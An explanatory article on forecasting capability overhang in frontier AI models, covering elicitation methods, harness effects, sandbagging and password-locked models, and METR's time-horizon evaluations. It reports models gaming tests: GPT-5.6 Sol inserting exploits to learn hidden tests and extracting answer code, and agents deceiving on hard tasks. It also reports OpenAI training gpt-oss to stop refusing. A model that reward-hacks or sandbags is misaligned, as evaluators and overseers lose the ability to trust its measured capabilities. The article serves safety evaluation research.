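# Forecasting capability overhang in frontier AI models

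## What a capability overhang is

A capability overhang is the difference between what an AI model has done in a test and what a particular person or organisation could get it to do with a given budget and by a given date. The term is used mostly in safety testing of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers and governments test these models for dangerous skills, such as breaking into computer networks and helping to make biological weapons, and the results affect whether developers release a model and how heavily they guard it. A test can miss a skill the model has if the testers write poor instructions or withhold a useful tool, or if nobody has yet found the method that brings the skill out. Forecasting the overhang means estimating how much the tests missed.

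### One model, two scores

In September 2026 ARC Prize, a non-profit that publishes tests of general reasoning, ran OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter harness. A harness is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and repeated attempts. The two harnesses differed in memory. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it had written. The Provider Adapter harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed the earlier part of the conversation when it grew long, which developers call compaction.

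OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had shown in July why memory matters so much. The official harness discarded the private reasoning of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, after every move, and it dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. Sol had to work out each game afresh at every turn. With retained reasoning and compaction switched on, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI has an interest in high scores for its own models, but ARC Prize ran Astra both ways itself and also found a large difference.

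The two headline figures, 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the Provider Adapter, come from different effort settings, which makes them slightly harder to compare. At maximum reasoning effort, the scores were 62.7% and 98.6%; two settings lower, they were 54.8% and 99.9%. Higher spending does not explain the difference, since the 99.9% run cost $18,817 and the 62.7% run cost $26,098. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed out that Astra reached 96.7% in the Provider Adapter with reasoning turned off, 34 points above its best score in the Standard harness. The most widely shared comparison, which TNW had also published, set Astra's 99.9% beside Sol's 7.8% from the Standard harness, so it reflected a change of harness as well as a change of model.

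Each score measures Astra with a particular harness and budget, so neither alone defines the model's capability. ARC Prize uses one to compare models through the same minimal interface and the other to measure how well a model performs with the features its developer built for it. In another set-up, Astra could write and run its own code, and it produced maze solvers and small software libraries for individual games. The higher score is more relevant to someone worried about misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to use a minimal interface.

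### Definitions and a formula

A model's *demonstrated capability*, D, is the best performance it has shown in a test, with the methods and budget of that test. Its *latent capability*, L, is the best performance that a stated actor could get from it, with a stated budget, by a stated date. *Elicitation* is work on a trained model to draw out its best performance, by prompts, tools, extra computation or fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). The overhang G is then

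G(a, b, t) = L(a, b, t) − D

where a is the actor, b the budget and t the date. D is a number from a finished test. Nobody observes L directly: a better result shows that L was at least that high, and no result shows that it was no higher.

Suppose testers had run only the Standard harness, so that D = 62.7%, and a customer wants Astra to play games of the same kind.

| Actor | Budget | Date | L, at least | G, at least |
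|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer who can retain the model's reasoning | $30,000 | September 2026 | 99.9% | +37.2 points |
| Customer with only a bare interface | $30,000 | September 2026 | 62.7% | 0 |
| Customer who can retain the model's reasoning | $5,000 | September 2026 | about 27% | about −36 points |
| Customer who can retain the model's reasoning | $5,000 | when prices have fallen to a quarter | 99.9% | +37.2 points |

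The first two rows use ARC Prize's scores. The third assumes that every game costs the same and that an unplayed game counts as a failure, so $5,000 pays for a little over a quarter of an $18,817 run. The price drop in the last row is invented. A negative G means the testers outspent the actor and their result overstates what this actor could do.

Because G depends on the actor, a tester has to decide whom the test represents. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes a red team (testers who play the attacker) as a substitute for the people who might misuse the model. The team's result bounds the risk only if it is at least as capable as those people. A hundred full-time contractors are probably more capable than the likely pool of lone terrorists, but no team can stand in for the whole machine-learning research community, which keeps improving its methods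 after the test ends. Outsiders may also have tools that the official test excludes. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source harness, claims 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3 with Claude Opus 5, whose official score was 30.16%. This self-reported score is comparable to the official one only if both come from the same games.

The date can matter as much as the actor. New Savanna's *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), a blog's copy of the announcement of a paper with that title, records that the added sentence "Let's think step by step" took OpenAI's GPT-3 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems. The sentence costs nothing to type. The paper that introduced this family of techniques, chain-of-thought prompting, had itself come out 19 months after the GPT-3 paper, and Matuschak, in *Chain-of-thought reasoning*, takes the delay as a sign that reliable evaluation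 before public release may be impossible. ("GPT-3" covered several successive versions, so the papers need not have tested identical models.)

The *elicitation gap* is the part of the overhang that methods known at the time of the test could have closed. It includes all 37.2 points in the first row of the table, because OpenAI had published the effect of the two settings more than a month earlier. Most of GPT-3's 61 points were outside it in 2020. Evaluators can shrink the elicitation gap by testing more carefully, but they can only forecast the rest of the overhang.

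### Other meanings of the word

Much of the 2026 writing about a "capability overhang" used the term in a different sense. OpenAI's *Ending the Capability Overhang* (2026), a policy report addressed to governments, uses it for the gap between what AI tools can do and what ordinary people use them for. The report measures this by how much reasoning ChatGPT does for each person. Among subscribers to the same paid plan, a user at the 95th percentile uses seven times as much reasoning as the median user, and the average OpenAI employee uses fifteen times as much. The report acknowledges in a footnote that this does not measure the true ceiling of the tools. A few days earlier, OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) had defined the overhang by the value that people capture from AI, and Osborne (2026), in *How countries can end the capability overhang*, had defined it as the gap between people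 who take advantage of the tools and everyone else. OpenAI published all three within a week, and each uses the term for a different quantity.

These accounts all focus on adoption, as does *The Overhang* (Mollick, 2026), which uses the term for the gap between what the models can do and what almost anyone does with them. On this view, the capability is already visible, and the question is why so few people use it. A safety tester has to work out whether the model has the capability at all. The two problems overlap in one of Mollick's anecdotes. He did not know that Astra could operate Blender, a sophisticated 3D modelling program, until it used Blender to make a trailer for his book.

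Older uses of the term concern hardware. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* uses it to mean that enough computing hardware to run many powerful AI systems already exists by the time someone writes the software. LessWrong's *Computing Overhang* emphasises that a new algorithm may use existing machines far more efficiently than earlier ones. In *Are We in an AI Overhang?*, published in July 2020, shortly after GPT-3 appeared, the machine-learning researcher Andy Jones applied the word to systems that people could have built for some time but had not, because nobody had realised it was possible. All of these uses concern AI that does not exist yet, whereas safety testers worry about an overhang in a model that somebody has already trained.

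That last sense goes back at least to 2022. That February, *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) described the underlying problem without using the term: a large model's average error falls predictably as developers scale it up, but its specific abilities appear unpredictably. Jack Clark, a co-author of the paper and co-founder of Anthropic, discussed a list of 137 abilities found in larger language models but not smaller ones in his newsletter that November (*Import AI 310*, Clark, 2022). He concluded that "today’s models are far more capable than we think" and that the overhang "just gets more and more significant". He seems to have already been familiar with the phrase, so this is an early use but perhaps not the first. Willison (2023) records Clark's remark from March 2023 that neither OpenAI nor its partners knew the true extent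 of GPT-4's abilities at its release.

Clark was mainly worried about skills that nobody had thought to test. Astra's 62.7% is a different case, because a test existed but elicited too little of the skill. An untested skill has no D, so a forecaster who only adds a correction to existing scores will leave it out.

### How a failed test becomes permission

A *capability threshold* is a level of capability at which a developer or a rule requires stronger safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published frameworks that use such thresholds. The developer names a dangerous level and tests whether the model reaches it. If the model's test results fall short of that level, the developer goes ahead with its ordinary safeguards.

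The trouble is that τ exists to limit what people can do with the model, which is L, and the test yields D. Going ahead is justified only if

D + G(a, b, t) < τ

for every actor, budget and date that the decision has to cover. Put the other way round, the overhang must be smaller than the margin τ − D. A developer who treats D < τ as enough has in effect forecast an overhang of zero. To see how easily this goes wrong, imagine a threshold of 30% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games. (No developer would set a danger level on puzzle games; the arithmetic is what matters.) GPT-5.6 Sol, at 13.3%, clears it with 16.7 points to spare, and then two settings in a programming interface add 25.

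Redwood Research allows for a safety margin of this kind to cover imperfect elicitation, and suggests a way to keep t short. While a model stays on the developer's own secure servers, the developer can repeat the tests as methods improve and respond if the results worsen. Once anyone can download the model, the developer cannot recall the copies, so the forecast has to hold for as long as the model remains useful to an attacker.

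Percentages work badly for this purpose near the top of a scale, where a better method than the one that reached 99.9% would show no visible gain. Forecasters therefore often use the *time horizon*, the length of task, measured in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated rate, usually 50%. A model with a 50% horizon of four hours succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person four hours, however long the model itself takes. The rate matters because a model's horizon is longer at 50% than at 80%. In January 2026 OpenAI, citing the evaluation organisation METR, wrote that frontier models had gone from one-minute tasks in 2022 to tasks of more than thirty minutes, which they complete "reliably", a term that does not specify a success rate. A measured horizon is itself a demonstrated capability, obtained with a particular harness and budget, so it has an overhang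 too.

### Revealing a skill or teaching it

Fine-tuning complicates the interpretation of L because, with enough examples, an actor might teach a model a skill it never had. A large G would then reflect the trainer's resources more than anything hidden in the model. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent skill and an absent one are hard to tell apart because both can give the same score before training and both can improve with training. The distinction matters for safety because an actor with few resources may be able to bring out a latent skill, while teaching an absent one takes more information.

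They propose to measure that information in bits. The model sees the training examples one at a time, and its loss on each is the number of bits it would need to encode the right answer, given its predictions so far. Excess description length (EDL) adds up how much worse the model does along the way than it does at the end:

EDL = Σᵢ (ℓᵢ − ℓ*)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on example i just before the model learns from it, and ℓ* is the finished model's average loss on new examples. Consider two hypothetical models that both start 3 bits per example above their final level. One stays there for 20 examples and then drops to its final level, so its EDL is 60 bits. The other improves steadily over 2,000 examples, with an average excess of 1.5 bits, so its EDL is 3,000 bits. The first pattern looks more like revealing an existing capability, and the second more like teaching a new one. The difference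 is not proof, because Donoway and colleagues also show that a single example can provide a lot of information about an underlying rule, and their support here comes from theory and toy models. *Latent Knowledge as a Predictor of Fact Acquisition* (2026) gives a similar hint, since the model it studied learned medical term–identifier pairs fastest when it already had partial knowledge of them.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model's current score can be a poor guide to how much training will improve it. The paper defines "reachability" as the highest expected performance that an allowed set of training procedures can attain from a model within a budget. Reachability minus the current score is close to G, but it specifies the allowed procedures instead of an actor and has no date. Mao, Yu and colleagues applied the same reinforcement learning,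 which rewards correct answers, to two checkpoints (saved states from the training of OLMo, an open model) that both scored 3.5% on synthetic arithmetic. The best run reached 8.5% from one checkpoint and 55% from the other.

They then replaced the rewards with coin tosses. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must come from something else, such as abilities the model already has. In one test they also replaced the questions with random tokens and kept only the instruction to solve a maths problem. A later checkpoint that began at 20.5% ended as high as 68.5%, but without the instruction it never passed 23%. Gains vary widely between runs. In one group of sixteen random-reward runs, the average gain was 4.5 points, while the best run climbed from 13.5% to 80%. The best run is the one that matters to an attacker who can train many copies and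 keep the best. The method rules out learning from the reward, though not every other kind of learning, and the main experiments use one small family of models.

Without a settled theory, evaluators draw the line between revealed and newly taught capabilities according to what they want to know. To find out which capabilities a model already has, they train it on some tasks and test it on tasks of a different kind. If an improvement carries over to the test tasks, they count it as revealed. Redwood Research describes this method and notes a weakness in it. A sandbagging model (one that deliberately underperforms on a test) could do its best on the training tasks and hold back only on the test tasks.

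When the question is misuse, L includes any skill the stated actor could get from the model with the money, data and time available, whether the model already had the skill or the actor taught it. Data is often the tightest of these limits, because a novice who wants a model's help with a weapon cannot write expert demonstrations of how to build one. An evaluator who fine-tunes a model on such demonstrations has measured the overhang for an actor who already has access to an expert or an expert's data, and should name that actor when reporting the result.

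## Drawing out what a model can do

Once an evaluator has named the actor, their job is to do to the model whatever that actor would do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025), from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), summarises a checklist for the institute's researchers: set a baseline, decide on the type of analysis, run a pilot study, keep test answers out of the training data, and write up failed attempts so that colleagues don't repeat them. AISI calls elicitation "part science, part craft" and treats its advice on the craft as provisional. NAAIMES, a network of nine countries and the European Union, gives more detailed guidance in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

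A sensible order is to choose the actor, remove refusals, improve the prompts and tools, raise the token budget until scores flatten, fine-tune, test on held-out tasks and read the failed runs. (A token is a short chunk of text, often a word or part of one.) Evaluators return to earlier steps whenever a later one reveals a problem.

### The steps in order

Choosing the actor takes little effort and keeps the evaluator from measuring the wrong L. AISI describes actors by their skill with elicitation techniques, the computing power they can afford, and their knowledge of the subject, which they need to write good prompts and judge the answers. OpenAI had to make this choice in 2025 before it released gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and retrain). *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical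 attacker with machine-learning expertise, good infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the means to collect data on harmful subjects and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not have trained a comparable model from scratch.

Refusals can also make a model look less capable than it is, because refusing a question earns the same score as failing it. The released gpt-oss scored zero on a set of long questions about biological threats because it declined to answer them. OpenAI gave it extra reinforcement learning that rewarded compliance, which brought refusals close to 0% without lowering its general science scores. After further training in biology, the model beat the experts' rough baseline of 20% on the same questions. Removing refusals is fairly easy for a developer, but an outside evaluator has to obtain a version without the safety training or rely on jailbreaks,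 which are prompts that get round it. NAAIMES asks evaluators to report whether the safeguards were on. The gain from removing refusals depends on the subject, and there was none to be had in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests because gpt-oss never refused.

Work on prompts and tools takes mostly staff time, and it keeps evaluators from mistaking a clumsy set-up for a weak model. AISI's techniques include giving the model a command line or internet access, generating several answers and keeping the best, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. NAAIMES recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect. It also warns that evaluators can overestimate a model if they adjust prompts on the same questions that produce the final score, because those prompts may not suit other questions. It suggests exploring by hand on two to five questions, tuning on 70–80% of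 the set and keeping 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. A 100-question test might be split into 3, 72 and 25. Each of the final 25 questions is then worth four percentage points, so guarding against overfitting makes the score less precise. NAAIMES calls the percentages a rule of thumb and says the absolute numbers matter more.

A larger token budget costs more money, but it prevents the evaluator from stopping a model that is still making progress. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes tests with Irregular, another evaluator of cyber skills, on models released through November 2025. The models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. A run at the higher limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60, though a full evaluation needs many tasks and several attempts at each. Success rates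 grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of percentage points. If that trend continued, another gain as large as the one from 10 million to 50 million tokens would require a budget of 250 million.

On a curve like that, scores may not flatten before the money runs out. Irregular proposes watching the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. Suppose an evaluator makes 100 attempts at each of three spending limits, and every attempt uses its full allowance:

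| Limit per attempt | Successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|
| $2 | 1 | $200 |
| $10 | 20 | $50 |
| $40 | 25 | $160 |

These numbers are invented, but AISI and Irregular found the same dip in the middle on their hard tasks. The $10 limit gives the best value, and a cost-conscious criminal might stop there. A state that badly wants the other five successes would pay for the $40 limit, so an evaluator imitating a state should too.

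Fine-tuning is usually the most demanding step, because it needs training data as well as computing power. It can reveal abilities that none of the evaluator's prompts brought out. For biology, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to use a web browser and gave it existing question sets and new material on finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, the skill in which it was furthest behind experts. Wallace and colleagues note that assembling some of this data probably took more expertise than a novice has, so their result is towards the upper end of what a novice could achieve.

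Held-out tasks show whether a model learned a skill in training or only memorized the answers. OpenAI trained gpt-oss on 264 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a prepared system to find a hidden string. The researchers used a separate public set to decide when to stop training and saved the professional-level challenges for the final score. Because the model had a browser, they also blocked websites that carried published solutions. Holding tasks out this way makes the best and hardest ones unavailable for training.

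Reading the failed runs takes hours of skilled work, and it catches failures unrelated to ability, such as a misread instruction, a formatting error or an unstated refusal. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* explains that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would let the model solve more tasks. When there are many transcripts, another language model can scan them, provided that people check a sample of its judgements. When OpenAI looked at how gpt-oss failed its cyber tasks, it found that the model managed time badly, had trouble with tools and tended to give up too soon. Those are general weaknesses in an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps), which helps explain why security training had done so little. They also suggest that a better harness (the software around the model) might have helped, since trouble with tools is partly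 the harness's fault.

### Bounding people and bounding the model

After these steps, an evaluator can make two different claims, and the evidence for one may not support the other. Joshua Clymer distinguishes them in a Redwood Research post on when elicitation bounds risk. Human-bounding elicitation sets an upper limit on what a human adversary could get a model to do by prompting it, retraining it or building tools around it. Generalization-bounding elicitation limits what the model might do on its own if something in deployment triggers behaviour that the test did not.

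The gpt-oss study is a human-bounding study, so it depends on the red team being at least as capable as the attackers. OpenAI had a good case that its team was, because it used its own best reinforcement-learning methods. In biology, the retrained model scored one point above OpenAI's o3 on one internal test and below it on the others. It roughly matched o3 on outside tests by the non-profit SecureBio. In cybersecurity, training produced a small gain on the professional challenges, within the margin of error. No model, including o3, solved any of the larger simulated networks without hints. OpenAI also tried training on another model's successful runs and letting gpt-oss choose the best of several possible next actions, but neither added more than four points. Only retrying still looked capable of raising the success rate much further. A fitted curve suggested that 367 attempts per challenge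 would bring it to 75%. An attacker could make that many attempts offline but would struggle to hide them on a live system.

OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability threshold, so it used o3 as a substitute for the threshold, and the comparison contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues say they may have fallen short of the worst case because their training sets were small, their harnesses were basic, and they did not restore the hazardous material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The bigger difficulty is that the study is good evidence only about what a well-funded attacker could have done with 2025 methods, and Clymer's argument covers only deployments in which the model and its surroundings stay fixed.

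Generalization-bounding elicitation relies on assumptions about the model. One approach is to prompt a "helpful-only" model, which the developer has trained to comply with every request. This works only if the evaluator has thought of every reason the model might underperform, the helpful-only training has removed most of them, and the rest are unlikely. An aversion to harmful tasks would probably show up in many places during training, so training would remove it, but sandbagging confined to a few important tasks might never show up.

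The other approach is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous task. This assumes that a model that would hold back on the test tasks also holds back on some of the training tasks, that the training signal penalises it for doing so, and that training then removes the behaviour. Clymer gives an example in which the first assumption fails. A developer randomly assigns five of ten dangerous tasks to training and the other five to testing. If the model holds back on only one task, and that task is in the test half, training never penalises it for holding back.

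The training signal can also be flawed, because human demonstrators and graders may be worse at a task than the model is. AI agents working on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did, so an agent trained to copy the humans might lose a strategy that suits it. Even a good signal may not be enough if the evaluator can collect only a handful of demonstrations, or if the model picks up the ability over weeks of use and no training run can reproduce it. Clymer considers these ordinary failures more worrying than the possibility that a model deliberately interferes with its own training.

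### How METR checked one measurement

In November 2025, METR published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max that shows how much a careful result can change with the test conditions. METR was concerned about AI systems that could greatly speed up AI research or survive outside human control, so it measured how well the model worked as an independent agent. It ran 170 tasks, mostly in software, and fitted a curve of the model's success rate against the time skilled people need for each task. The 50% time horizon was 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. METR then looked for reasons this estimate might be too low.

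| Condition | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Main result | 2 h 42 min |
| OpenAI's Codex harness | under 1 h |
| Seven suspect tasks removed | 3 h 28 min |
| Cheating counted as success | about 3 h 50 min |
| Cheating counted, suspect tasks removed | about 5 h 15 min |
| Composite of the best agent on each task | about 10 h |
| Composite, suspect tasks removed | 15 h 35 min |

METR allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its highest budget yet at the time, partly because OpenAI's interface made METR's harness use more tokens per action. The model gained little beyond 5 million. On AISI's cyber tasks, new solutions were still appearing between 10 and 50 million tokens, so a budget that is large enough in one field may be too small in another. Token counts from different harnesses are hard to compare, so each evaluator needs to plot its own curve of performance against tokens.

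Codex seemed to do worse than METR's usual harness, even though it is OpenAI's own product. METR suspects that Codex suits a different way of working from the one METR's tasks require. A simple harness with compaction, which helped so much on ARC-AGI-3, also seemed to do worse than the usual harness, though METR had spent far less time developing the simple one. These runs did not use exactly the same tasks as the main result. They make it less likely that an obvious alternative would have beaten METR's harness, but an untried harness could still do better.

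METR found the seven suspect tasks by reading failed runs from an earlier version of the model. Some tasks were ambiguous, and others assumed tools that the agent did not have. Removing them raised the horizon by 28%, but METR calls the procedure highly biased because it inspected only failures, so a broken task that the model passed by luck would have stayed in. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion, so the comparison between the two models did not change, which is reassuring for judging whether the newer model is on trend. But a capability threshold is usually an absolute level, so the 28% difference can still affect whether a model appears to reach it.

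Cheating made a larger difference. An automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs as possible reward hacks, in which the model gets a passing score without doing the task as intended. Reviewers confirmed 14, and METR counted them as failures. Treating them as successes and also removing the suspect tasks nearly doubles the horizon. METR considers its stricter scoring fair, which is reasonable if the question is whether the model can do the work. However, a model that finds unintended shortcuts has shown some other skill.

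METR used the composite agent to find the highest score its test suite could measure. It combined the best result from any agent on each task and treated them as the work of a single agent. The composite's horizon was about 10 hours, so the suite could have measured a much better model than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and a lack of hard tasks did not limit that model's score of 2 hours 42 minutes. The 10-hour figure is biased upwards because METR selected the best results after the runs, which favours lucky ones, and some may involve cheating. METR doubts that anyone could build a real agent that came close to it with one attempt per task, so the composite should not be read as an estimate of L.

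METR relied partly on OpenAI's statements that it had not suppressed any relevant capabilities and had shared every technique it knew of that would drastically improve performance. METR assumed these statements were true and did not verify them. It also looked for sandbagging in 81 transcripts that showed the model's reasoning and found no sign of it, but regarded this as weak evidence. METR had little time for the work. OpenAI reported a possible bug in the model on 12 November, METR collected its main results after that, and OpenAI received a draft of the report on 14 November. METR concluded that none of the checks changed its view of the risk, and it used the measurement as the starting point for a six-month projection.

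### Recovering a capability planted in advance

METR could vary the conditions, but it could not know the model's full ability. To test an elicitation method, researchers need a model whose hidden ability they have already measured. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The researchers then try to match the model's password score without using the password, and any shortfall measures what the elicitation method missed.

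On tasks with long answers, such as writing code or solving maths problems, a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer conveys so little information. Training on one subject usually restored performance on the others too, even when each had its own password. When the demonstrations came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed far below its own hidden level, and adding more demonstrations did not help. Greenblatt and colleagues point out that this weakens evaluations such as Anthropic's 2024 tests of Claude 3, which used demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

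They also tried reinforcement learning, for cases where nobody can demonstrate a task but a grader can recognise a correct answer. It recovered most of the hidden performance in coding and in explaining bugs when the locked model's visible answers were good enough to begin with. In maths, the visible answers were so poor that the model rarely produced one worth rewarding, and the results were worse. The method also needs a lot of data. One version generated 640 answers in each of 50 rounds, or 32,000 in all, whereas a single good demonstration had often been enough.

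*The Elicitation Game* (2025) posed the same kind of problem using a model designed to resist elicitation more strongly. On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability from both the older and the newer type of model, while activation steering, which adjusts a model's internal signals as it runs, did not. On code generation, only fine-tuning worked on the newer type. Combining methods seemed to help, but the paper recommends fine-tuning whenever evaluators have the access it requires. An evaluation that uses only prompts could succeed on one task and fail completely on another with the same model.

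These results may not apply to natural gaps. Greenblatt and colleagues note that their models follow a simple rule about a password, whereas a naturally hidden ability may depend on context in more complicated ways. They also trained the locked models to be good at the tasks, which may have made the skill unusually easy to draw out. The models' weak answers also imitated strong ones, which gave reinforcement learning something to build on that might be missing in a real model. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) adds that if a planted gap is easy to close, success may reflect the weakness of the test model more than the strength of the method.

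Some newer work avoids the problem by studying ordinary models. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* (2025) found that training as few as 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the performance missing after pretraining. *Bits That Count* (2026) applies Donoway and colleagues' excess description length and reports that a few bits of information, sometimes from one example, can unlock a large part of a model's best performance when the model already has the ability. Both results are consistent with those from the password-locked models and make it more plausible that a small amount of training can also expose gaps that arise naturally, but they do not establish how often it will miss one.

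Planted gaps are therefore most useful for catching bad methods. If a procedure can't recover an ability known to be present, evaluators have no reason to trust it when it finds nothing in a real model. Passing the test is only weak evidence that a procedure works. Clymer is more hopeful, and thinks success across a varied collection of planted gaps would be fairly strong evidence, because the effect of fine-tuning should not depend much on why a model underperforms. But he also points out that researchers can't plant a gap for an ability nobody has yet observed, because there is no known score to recover.

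## Recognising that elicitation has weakened

An elicitation method that gets the best performance from one generation of models can fail on the next. Newer models find more loopholes in the tests, pass the hardest tasks available, or recognise that they are being tested. Evaluators may also have too little time or access to apply the method properly. For a forecast, it matters whether each problem lowers or raises the score, because a score that is too low hides part of the overhang, while one that is too high exaggerates what the model can do. Some problems move the score in no predictable direction and only widen the range of values that fit the evidence.

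### Cheating and the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation

In June 2026 METR tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol before its public release. OpenAI provided the finished model, a version described as "railfree", access to the model's raw reasoning, and a guide to setting up the Codex harness. METR ran Sol on Time Horizon 1.1, its suite of software tasks, and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with its usual type of harness.

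METR counts a run as cheating if the model raises its score by exploiting a bug in the test environment or by using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, Sol put exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests for grading its work. In another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. METR's estimate of Sol's time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR scored these runs.

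| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discarded | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Counted as successes | over 270 h | not reported |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. When METR counted cheating as success, Sol's horizon rose by a factor of about 24. Seven months earlier, the same choice had raised GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's horizon by a factor of about 1.4.

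The way METR calculates a horizon helps to explain the size of the jump. It fits a curve to the model's results, in which the chance of success on a task is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a skilled person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Take β = 0.6 as an illustration. On a 30-hour task, a model with a horizon of 11.3 hours would succeed 36% of the time, one with a horizon of 71 hours 63%, and one with a horizon of 270 hours 79%. METR's suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the two higher horizons are extrapolations beyond anything METR could test. A fairly small number of runs on the longest tasks can therefore decide whether the horizon comes out at a day and a half of work or at nearly seven weeks.

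METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement. The standard method depends on detecting every cheating run and treating each one as evidence that the model could not do the task. Discarding the cheating runs left no data for several of the most informative long tasks, and counting them as successes produced a figure far outside the range in which METR trusts its suite. METR relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend, and concluded that Sol was not far beyond the best existing models and could not fully automate AI research.

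When a model cheats on a task, scoring the run as a failure makes the result too low if the model could have solved the task honestly, and scoring it as a success makes the result too high if the model lacked the skill. Leaving the run out avoids both errors but may remove the hardest tasks, since METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that agents routinely overreached or deceived when they faced hard tasks. METR also found cheating in some apparently successful runs on very long tasks. Undetected cheating can only raise the score, so evaluators need to read successful runs as well as failed ones.

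A large difference between the strict and lenient scores is the clearest warning. It means that the existing runs cannot settle the matter, however carefully someone rescores them. New runs might, if the evaluator first fixes the bugs and states plainly what the task forbids. METR believes that the wording of prompts and instructions affects how often models cheat. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, OpenAI attributes some of Sol's misbehaviour in coding work to reading the user's instructions too permissively. Clearer rules would therefore probably produce more honest attempts, though a model that strongly pursues a passing score could still look for a way around them.

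### Tests that are too easy

METR had reached a different limit in May, when it estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of "at least 16 hours". It added a notice to its public tracker, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on the same day it added the model, saying that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

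The suite had few long tasks, even after METR (2026) enlarged it in January from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take eight hours or longer from 14 to 31. Only five took 16 hours or more. With six runs per task, METR's usual number, those five provide 30 runs, but repeated runs of one task reveal little about other tasks of the same length. To locate a 50% horizon well, an evaluator needs both shorter and longer tasks. If a model passes most of the longest tasks, the suite has nearly no tasks longer than its horizon, so the estimate depends on extrapolating the fitted curve.

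One symptom, which appears before scores reach the ceiling, is that the result starts to depend on analytical choices that used to make little difference. In a March research note, METR (2026) tried several such choices on Claude Opus 4.6, which then had the longest measured horizon.

| Analysis of Claude Opus 4.6 | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Standard | 11 h 59 min |
| All tasks under 15 minutes counted as passed | about 9 h |
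| Estimated correction for errors in task lengths | about 8 h |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |

The second row gives the model extra successes, yet its 50% horizon falls because the fitted curve becomes steeper. Opus 4.6 occasionally failed very easy tasks, and a curve fitted to those failures slopes gently, so it reaches 50% at a longer task length. When METR counted the easy tasks as passed, the steeper curve crossed 50% at a shorter task length. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to just over two hours.

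The drop in the last row came almost entirely from five public AI research tasks on which Opus 4.6 did very well. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR thinks the scores are legitimate. A handful of tasks can change the result by 40% even when their scores are legitimate.

Task lengths are another source of error. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within about a factor of three of a task's true length. When no person has completed a task, METR uses researchers' estimates, and it thinks 80% of these fall within a factor of four. The longest recorded times are more likely than the others to be overestimates, which makes the estimated horizons of the best models too long. METR puts the correction at around 30% but cannot rule out anything from zero to 60%.

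*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a LessWrong post from November, found a bias in the other direction. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, and taking failed human attempts into account raised the horizons by 28–47%. The horizons' doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the rate of progress is much more certain than any one model's horizon. ErnestScribbler also notes that METR may have given harder tasks to stronger people, which could bias the trend itself and cannot be tested with the public data.

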